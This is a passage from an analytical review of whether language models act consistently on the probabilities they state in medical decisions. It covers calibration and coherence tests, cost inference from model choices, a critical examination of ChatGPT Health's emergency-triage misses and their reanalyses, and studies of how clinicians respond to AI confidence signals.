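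Lee and colleagues adapted MedJev using clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that also supplied the test patients. If the notes included those of test patients, the model's training data could have revealed some of the deaths it later had to predict. That could explain only a small part of its ability to rank patients by risk, since the general-purpose model underlying MedJev had an AUROC of 0.899 without training on those notes. A cleaner test would use new patients whose outcomes are still unknown when the model gives its estimates.

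## Experiments on whether models act on the probabilities they state

Suppose a model tells the man with the pain in his side that he has a 10% chance of needing emergency care and advises him to stay at home. If the model based its advice on that probability, he can check whether the advice fits his own priorities. At 10%, staying at home is the better choice only if a missed emergency is less than nine times as bad as a needless referral, and he may think it is much worse than that. If the model reached its advice in some other way, the 10% doesn't explain the advice, even if it is well calibrated.

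Calibration tests can't show whether a model's recommendations follow from the probabilities it states, because they compare those probabilities only with outcomes. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing a game with hidden information, points out that a model can act consistently on badly miscalibrated probabilities, or state calibrated ones and act incoherently.

### Two tests that don't require the model's costs

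Checking whether a model's action matches its stated probability requires knowing how the model weighs one kind of error against the other, which nobody knows. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that don't require this knowledge. They ask the model for a probability in one context and for a decision about the same patient in another, then check whether any roughly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have made those decisions.

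Their definition of "roughly rational" is broad. The decision-maker takes each action a with some probability q_a, and chooses these probabilities to maximise

Σ_a q_a × (expected utility of a) − C(q),

where C is a strictly convex function that makes some mixtures of actions more costly than others. One choice of C describes someone who usually but not always takes the better action, and another describes someone reluctant to depart from a default policy. The utility of an action may depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If it could also depend on the patient's description, some utility would fit any behaviour at all.

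The sufficiency test checks whether the action carries information about the outcome that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients and diagnoses the illness in 50 of them. If its decisions depend on nothing about the patients except the 30%, then chance determines which 50 it picks, and about the same share of each half should be ill. Suppose instead that 25 of the 50 diagnosed patients are ill, and only 5 of the other 50. The 30% is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill, but the model fails the test. A doctor who saw only the number would treat all 100 alike, although the risk was 50% in one half and 10% in the other. Risk aversion can't explain a failure, because a risk-averse person who believed the risk was 30% for every patient would have no reason to diagnose the ill ones more often.

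The monotonicity test checks whether actions shift consistently as the stated probability rises. With two actions, the share of patients diagnosed as ill should go up. The models in this study could also defer, so the test needs a way to order three actions. Let d_a be the utility of action a for an ill patient minus its utility for a well one. For a roughly rational decision-maker, the average

Σ_a q_a(p) × d_a

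never falls as p rises, and it rises whenever the mix of actions changes. Because the values of d_a are unknown, Yamin and colleagues divide the stated probabilities into five equal-count bins and search for the values, between 0 and 1, that make the smallest rise between neighbouring bins as large as possible. If even the best values leave a fall somewhere, the model violates the test.

### Results on four diagnostic tasks

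Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each case. Two tasks used real data, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two used probability models built by a paediatric expert, for fever and for colic in crying infants. Each language model said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. Answering no to the first question counted as deferral.

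All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers trained one program to predict illness from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the action | Monotonicity test, by task |
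|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 strict passes, 2 weak |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 strict passes, 1 weak |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 strict passes, 2 weak |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 strict passes, 1 weak, 1 violation |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the gaps are small for the strongest models. Their conclusion is fair on average, but for heart disease the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek R1.

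The count of 16 failures out of 16 may overstate the problem. It is based on conditional mutual information, which is zero if the action adds no information. The other measure, the reduction in prediction error, was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. The five repetitions of each case share one outcome, which can make actions look more informative than they are, and the paper describes a safeguard against this only for the prediction measure.

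After the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities with an order-preserving function, all 16 combinations still failed, and in 15 of them the action carried more information beyond the stated probability than before. This makes sense because such a function can merge different probabilities into one but cannot separate cases that had the same probability, so the action can add more information.

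In the monotonicity test, nine combinations passed strictly, meaning that actions shifted in a consistent direction at every step where they changed. In six others, the results at some step were compatible with no shift. The one violation, by Llama 4 Scout on fever, was slight. No model passed strictly on diabetes, possibly because some models deferred on nearly every patient, so their actions hardly changed with the probability.

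Passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues prove that, apart from a technicality, no outside test can check more than these two conditions without making assumptions about the model's utilities. A model could still pass if it were sophisticated enough to misreport its beliefs on purpose, if its probabilities were badly wrong, or if it gave little weight to missing a heart attack. A pass also applies only to cases like those in the test.

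### Inferring a model's costs from its choices

If a model's choices roughly follow its stated probabilities, an observer can work out how heavily the model would have to weigh each kind of error to make those choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, did this for the same models and tasks. The group later applied the method to emergency triage.

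Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 3 and a deferral 0.5. At a stated probability p, diagnosing the illness costs 1 − p on average, ruling it out costs 3p and deferring costs 0.5. The cheapest course is to rule the illness out below 17%, defer between 17% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. The researchers work backwards from the choices to the costs. To allow for inconsistent choices, they assume that the probability of an action is proportional to

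exp(−expected cost of the action),

and find the costs that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, since doubling all the costs and the assumed amount of randomness would predict the same choices.

The researchers also asked each model directly how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. All the models gave missed cases more relative weight in their answers than their choices implied. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and each set of weights.

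| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same choices that the costs were then meant to explain. The choices of a model that defers almost every time are also easy to match. More importantly, the prompt asked what the costs "should be", so a model could have answered correctly about good medical practice and still decided differently. Still, the results show that a doctor can't learn how a model weighs errors by asking it this question.

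Telling a model how heavily to weigh each type of error only partly worked. The inferred ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but often stopped short or went too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and even more often for DeepSeek R1. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which models stated their uncertainty fairly accurately but acted as if errors hardly mattered, even when penalties were severe.

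This is compatible with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit or withdraw its answer, which also held for four reasoning models. If a model submits every answer it is more than 60% confident in, whatever the penalty for a mistake, its confidence predicts its behaviour perfectly and the penalty has no effect.

Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the costs that the models appeared to apply. They deferred less, as if deferral now had a higher cost. Yamin and colleagues gave the models the true probability and predicted how much this would help. Their predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual benefit when they assumed fixed costs, and at 0.75 when they allowed the costs to change. A hospital that pastes a risk calculator's result into the prompt may therefore change how readily the model commits to a diagnosis, as well as its estimate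 of the patient's risk.

### Evidence from newer models

Stronger models seem to act more consistently on the probabilities they state. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models, up to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases. The cases came from three fields, including screening for chronic kidney disease, with 500 from each. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, sometimes with stated costs or betting odds. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 answers.

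For the most capable models, this number ranked withheld answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models often acted at different thresholds depending on whether a decision with the same payoffs was presented as a bet, a pair of costs or an explicit cut-off. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

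The failures in the sufficiency test may also have a milder explanation if the stated probability is an imperfect reading of a hidden belief. A model that believes 8% but writes 10% may act on the 8%. The belief can also change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability and a decision from separate contexts may therefore rest on different beliefs, even if each follows sensibly from its own reasoning.

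In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an independent group (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used artificial problems with known probabilities and losses to measure how much harm comes from wrong probabilities and how much from failing to act on them. For example, if a false alarm has a loss of 2, a missed case has a loss of 8 and the true probability of illness is 30%, the expected loss is 1.4 for treating the patient and 2.4 for not treating, so not treating adds 1.0. If the model states 10% and doesn't treat, the added loss comes from its belief, because not treating would be right at 10%. If it states 30% and still doesn't treat, the added loss comes from its decision. A model that states 10% but treats anyway adds no loss, because its two errors cancel.

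With reasoning on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors of either kind on the simplest problems. On harder problems, most of their loss came from wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on the probabilities it stated. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore make the advice worse without making the stated probabilities much worse.

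### Probabilities that move when costs appear

The tests so far mostly compare a probability stated without any mention of costs with a decision made separately. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, had models state both at once. They turned rows from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission and loan defaults, into 200 written cases. Each case appeared with five pairs of costs, which set decision thresholds from 9% to 91%, and in eight framings, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or starting an intervention. They tested six models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5.

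For each case, the researchers first averaged five probabilities that the model stated without seeing any costs. They then measured how far the probability stated with the decision differed from that average. Costs should not change the probability of an event, but some difference arises simply because a model's answers vary. The researchers estimated this chance difference and removed it with

excess = √(measured difference² − chance difference²).

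A measured difference of 20 percentage points with a chance difference of 8 would leave an excess of about 18.

When the models answered without reasoning first, the excess was 16 to 24 points. With a threshold of 9%, a shift of that size could easily reverse a decision. The shift also limits what a calibration test can establish, because a model that is well calibrated when asked only for a probability may state a quite different one next to its advice.

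Between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions also contradicted the probability in the same response when the model did not reason first. When the models reasoned first, this fell to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, but the three smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired a model's own cost-free probability with the best action at that probability. The examples contained no real outcomes, so the training could make the models more coherent but could not directly make their probabilities more accurate. In the version without reasoning, the excess shift fell to between 2 and 12 points, and every model contradicted itself less often, including on subjects outside the training data. But when training left out a type of framing, such as bets and trades, 16%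 to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Training with reasoning brought contradictions below 2% for the three stronger models on familiar framings, but on unfamiliar types, three of the six models did worse than they had with reasoning and no training.

Training a model to state better probabilities does not reliably improve its decisions. Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for accurate probabilities on three tasks, one of them based on simulated clinical notes. The probabilities improved, but decisions made in a separate conversation improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but made the probabilities only slightly better. Rewarding accurate probabilities on some examples and good decisions on others improved both. A developer who trains only for calibration should therefore test the model's advice separately.

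Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models could detect missing costs. In half of the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes an intervention takes. Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that nothing was missing. After training, they did so in 85% to 99.7% of cases. The best results came from using one trained model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision if none were missing.

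Patients who describe their symptoms to a chatbot rarely say how bad a needless trip to hospital would be for them. A triage service can't turn all these patients away, so its developer has to decide for them how to weigh a needless trip against a missed emergency, or let the model apply a weighting that nobody has chosen.

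## Emergency triage by ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. The service gives health guidance directly to the public, including advice on how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version had only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Each of the 60 written cases had 16 variants, making 960 prompts. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle to getting care or a remark by family or friends playing down the symptoms.

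Three physicians independently used published guidelines to judge how urgent each vignette was. They chose among four levels: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two adjacent levels that both counted as correct.

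The prompt required a short explanation, one of the four levels and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The service had to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

The service missed 33 of the 64 clear emergencies (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. All 64 came from four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

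| Emergency | Information given | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Measurements as well | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Measurements as well | 5 of 16 |

A journal reviewer objected that the variants hardly changed the service's answers, so the 960 prompts were not 960 separate tests. In a further test on 27 January, the service sent all 128 cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. In the asthma vignette with measurements, for example, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was raised, a warning sign of respiratory failure, but the service treated the patient's ability to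 speak in full sentences as reassuring.

The service's stated confidence was almost no help in identifying these errors. It averaged 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and it didn't predict which variants of the same vignette the service would get wrong. These figures imply an average confidence of about 79% over all 960 answers, of which 81% were right. The stated confidence was therefore close to calibrated on average, even though the service missed half of the clear emergencies.

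Other chatbots have the same weakness. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Some newer models may do better. *ELICITED* (2026), a test of triage in conversations based on health records, found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency.

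### Objections to the test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said the service is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company worked on safety. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that real users give less complete information than the vignettes, so the service would be unlikely to do better with them. But they had no data on actual use, and a patient who can answer questions might supply facts that a vignette leaves out.

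Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the result depends on the prompt. They gave the basic variant of all 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four formats. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
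|---|---|---|
| Original | Original answer template | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Two language models assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels. They classed every free-text miss on the rewritten cases as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, but the advice was often more urgent. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the tested models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. About 60% of all free-text answers to the rewritten cases made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation rescues the models' performance,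 but the revised version says this is not supported in general.

These results show that a miss rate near 50% can come partly from the answer format, but they don't show that the format explains ChatGPT Health's misses, because the researchers could not test the service. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that it missed only one of the four emergencies in the basic variant. That count makes the service look better than it was, because the basic variant was the only one of 16 variants of the asthma case without measurements that it got right. With the original prompt, the six other models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs, while the service did so in 3 of 16. The answer format was the same, so it can't explain that difference by itself.

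The reference answers can also be disputed. A physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma cases clearly required the emergency department. Without the asthma cases, the service would have missed 5 of 32 emergencies, or 16%. Dropping only the asthma case without measurements would leave 18 misses in 48, or 38%. The second figure seems fairer, because the measurements in the other asthma case indicate real danger and three physicians had agreed on the label.

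### Comparing the service with its underlying model

Yamin and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reanalysed the test in July 2026 to find out whether the service had failed to recognise emergencies or had recognised them and given the wrong advice. They excluded the 384 cases in which the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours, leaving 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. The service had recommended the emergency department in 48% of the emergencies and about 10% of the other cases.

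The tested version of ChatGPT Health was no longer available, so the researchers used GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on, along with GPT-5.4, two Claude models and two DeepSeek models. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in total. Each model gave a probability and, separately, a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency department now.

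The stated probabilities ranked patients very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 or above in all 18 configurations, but most configurations were poorly calibrated. The high AUROCs are weaker evidence of good ranking than the 576 cases suggest, because those cases are variants of only 36 vignettes. A model could score well by ranking four vignettes about asthma and ketoacidosis above the other 32.

### Whether unstated priorities caused the failure

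Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against needless referrals, which nobody had specified, can explain much of the service's failure. On this account, the underlying model could identify which patients were in danger, but the service set too high a probability threshold for sending them to hospital.

A threshold set too high can't account for the whole result. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of emergencies caught against the share of needless referrals as the threshold falls. If the curve passes through the service's result, it can be no higher than 48% up to the point where 10% of the other patients are referred, and no higher than 100% after that. The area is therefore at most

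0.10 × 0.48 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.948.

GPT-5-mini's probabilities had an AUROC of at least 0.95, so almost no single threshold on them could have produced the service's decisions. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than would be possible using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same rate of needless referrals. They suggest that the service may not have weighed missed emergencies against needless referrals consistently.

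The errors by medical field support the same conclusion. The service sent patients with acute facial weakness to the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses, although the physicians thought seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours was soon enough. It sent patients with asthma attacks there in only 4 of 32. A general reluctance to refer would not produce this pattern if the service ranked the asthma attacks as more urgent. It may have ranked them wrongly, or it may have treated missing a possible stroke as worse than missing an asthma attack, which a single cost ratio can't represent.

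The models' default behaviour is also evidence against the explanation. When the prompt gave no priorities, the other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. The cost ratios that Yamin and colleagues inferred from the models' choices moderately to strongly favoured safety. Leaving the priorities unstated therefore doesn't normally make these models refer too few patients. Something specific to ChatGPT Health may have done so, but OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration.

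The difference in questions could also matter. The service had to choose among four levels of care, including seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, while the stand-in models only had to decide whether to send the patient to the emergency department. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined how three small open models process triage cases internally. A simple classifier could identify emergencies from a model's internal activity while it processed a case, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The signal was weaker when the model chose an answer letter. This is consistent with the idea that a model can represent an emergency internally and still give the wrong advice, but it doesn't show how the model weighs different kinds of error.

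The reanalysis makes a good case that the underlying model could have supported better decisions, but it doesn't establish that a missing statement of priorities caused the bad decisions.

### Stating the cost ratio in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit, using seven cost ratios from 1/100 to 100. For a ratio of 10, which implies a decision threshold of about 9%, the prompt assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost.

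With a ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering a threshold usually adds some false alarms, but it can add none if almost all the patients just below the old threshold are emergencies, which is plausible in a test with so few distinct cases. The prompt may also have changed more than the threshold, for example by making the model consider the case more carefully.

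The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratios closely when they reasoned first, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their thresholds. The Claude models changed theirs in the right direction at every reasoning level but not by enough, especially at the most extreme ratios. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of the costs had similar effects.

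Yamin and colleagues recommend stating priorities in ordinary language. But the prompt they reproduce gives numerical costs and tells the model it has training in decision analysis, so a vaguer instruction such as "err on the side of caution" might work less well.

A model can also follow the cost ratio exactly and still make bad decisions if its probabilities are wrong.

### Choosing a threshold from local cases

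A hospital can avoid this problem by finding the threshold that works best for the model's stated probabilities. Staff collect past cases, have physicians decide which were emergencies, and ask the model for the probability that each was an emergency. They then try every possible threshold, add up the harm from the errors each one produces, and keep the one with the lowest total.

Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 cases and assigns 10 penalty points to each missed emergency and 1 to each needless referral. The last column shows the total penalty points if the hospital refers everyone whose stated probability is at least the value in that row.

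| Stated probability | Patients | Emergencies | Observed frequency | Cost with this cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 0 | 0% | 904 |
| 20% | 300 | 6 | 2% | 504 |
| 40% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 270 |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 400 |

If the hospital treated the probabilities as accurate, it would apply the 9% threshold and refer every patient rated 20% or higher, at a cost of 504. A cut-off of 40% nearly halves that cost. The model is miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.134, but its probabilities still rank patients correctly, so the hospital can use past cases to choose the cut-off. This method doesn't correct the probabilities, so a patient who reads "40%" still gets an estimate that is far too high.

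The cut-off stops working if the same stated probability corresponds to a different risk. Suppose the hospital offers the model to the public, and the odds of an emergency among its users are a tenth of what they were in the reviewed cases. If emergencies and other cases look the same as before, the risk at a stated 40% falls from 15% to 1.7%, well below the 9% threshold. The hospital should then refer only patients with a stated 70%, whose risk is now about 13%. Using that higher cut-off where emergencies are more common would miss too many of them.

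A new model or a reworded prompt can change the stated probabilities in the same way. OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records, in July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). A hospital that had fitted a probability cut-off to an earlier version of such a service would have to recheck that cut-off.

No cut-off can correct a wrong ranking, such as when asthma attacks get lower probabilities of being an emergency than harmless facial weakness. A local sample with few emergencies of that kind may not reveal the error. Even if a cut-off catches all 10 emergencies in a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit). Yamin and colleagues chose their best cut-offs and scored them on the same cases, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would on new patients.

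### Counting uncertain cases as emergencies

Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases: the 960 original ones and 288 from the additional tests. This time they counted a case as an emergency if the physicians thought the emergency department might be necessary, even if the physicians also accepted seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. This made 640 of the cases (51%) emergencies, compared with 11% in the first analysis. Only 192 of the 640 were clear emergencies.

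The AUROCs fell from 0.95 or above to between 0.86 and 0.94 because the new definition required the models to rank uncertain cases above all the non-emergencies, which is harder than ranking clear emergencies above them. The models had not become worse at assessing any patient.

The service's results depend just as much on the definition. It caught 31 of the 64 emergencies in the first analysis, or 48%. Adding only the 128 textbook emergencies would raise this to 159 of 192, or 83%. With the uncertain cases included as well, the figure is 42%, with 8% needless referrals. (The reanalysis attributes these last two figures to GPT-5-mini, but they are probably the service's own, since its roughly 50 needless referrals in the first analysis are 8% of the 608 non-emergencies here.)

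Calibration error can change even more. Suppose a model states 90% for the 64 clear emergencies in the original 960 cases, 50% for the 384 uncertain cases and 5% for the other 512. The table shows the model's results under four ways of counting the uncertain cases.

| Uncertain cases | Emergencies | ECE | Needless referrals at a 9% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 64 of 576 | 0.056 | 0 |
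| All count as emergencies | 448 of 960 | 0.233 | 0 |
| None count as emergencies | 64 of 960 | 0.233 | 384 |
| Half count as emergencies | 256 of 960 | 0.033 | 192 |

The model's 50% might fairly summarise the physicians' doubt, but it looks far too low in the second row and far too high in the third. Leaving the cases out avoids choosing between the rows, but it removes the patients for whom a probability would be most useful.

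Counting every uncertain case as an emergency also builds a preference for caution into the outcome labels. Recalibrating a model on those labels and then applying a cost ratio of 10 would count that preference twice, which Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against. It would send more patients to hospital than the ratio justifies.

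## How clinicians and patients respond to stated confidence

A calibrated probability improves a decision only if the reader acts differently in the right cases. Calibration scores can't measure this because they only compare the model's probabilities with outcomes. Most experiments with clinicians compare showing a probability with hiding it, and few compare a well-calibrated probability with a badly calibrated one.

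### What readers infer from an answer

Most chatbot answers contain no probability, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers do this. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence by their token probabilities. They then showed 122 people the answers with the models' normal explanations, without the token probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

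The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The readers were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions they were mainly overconfident. The choice of questions probably contributed to this, because the researchers picked them evenly across levels of model confidence. As a result, the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, and a reader who expected a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

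In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The answers had a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, less certain wording lowered readers' estimates of the chance that an answer was right. Longer explanations raised those estimates but didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

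Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the token probability, such as "I am not sure" paired with a low probability. Readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with normal explanations, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better source, so a patient who can call a doctor might benefit more.

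In 2024, Kim and colleagues studied first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." in a medical setting. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should I Trust This?* that the experiment found such wording affects both trust and reliance, with the effect depending heavily on the exact phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the experiment as evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant.

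### Experiments that showed or hid a number

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. GPT-4o's advice was right about 73% of the time. It either named one drug or gave percentages for two, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A", and each format came with or without an explanation. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before and after seeing the advice. The table shows the average share they gave the right drug afterwards.

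| GPT-4o's advice | One drug, no explanation | Percentages, no explanation | One drug, explained | Percentages, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.0% | 85.7% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Wrong | 10.4% | 18.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| All questions | 68.1% | 67.7% | 72.1% | 70.4% |

Percentages made the students follow the advice less closely, whether it was right or wrong. Without explanations, the harm when the advice was right almost cancelled out the benefit when it was wrong. Some of that benefit may have come from the second drug, which could be the right one, rather than from the expression of doubt.

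When the AI's advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered the share of students who chose the right drug by 6.6 points if the advice came with percentages and by 3.1 points if it didn't. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages amplify the harm done by explanations. But among students who saw wrong advice with an explanation, 11.6% chose the right drug when percentages were shown and 7.3% when they weren't. A better reading is that the explanations removed much of the caution that the percentages had created. The researchers used how far students changed their minds to estimate how accurate they thought the AI was. For wrong advice given with percentages, adding an explanation raised that estimate from 72% to 80%.

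A confidence signal helped practising doctors in a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating with a traffic light. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

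According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the rating was the average of confidence ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, not ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and green only at 100%. The trial therefore supports giving doctors a second opinion from several models together with a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but it can't separate the two effects. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes on its own.

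In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, expert doctors assessed 200 hospital cases with or without a model trained to point out uncertainty. With the model, they did 10.7% better at recognising uncertain cases, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate.

Physicians also respond to signs of reliability other than stated confidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed 46 physicians a language model's answers to dermatology questions, with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. Part of this difference may arise because physicians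 who are already persuaded by an answer judge its citations more favourably. Still, a modest stated confidence may have little effect when the answer comes with a persuasive citation.

### Experiments that changed how accurate the signal was

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinicians respond to a wrong event probability. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Some estimates agreed with expert opinion, and others were off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

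The residents recommended the right management in 84% of cases with a sound estimate and 67% with a wrong one. Almost all of the drop came from the ten early-stage residents, whose accuracy fell from 77% to 45%, while the ten advanced residents' accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. In malignant cases, the early-stage residents were right 23 times out of 25 with a sound estimate and 12 times out of 25 with a wrong one.

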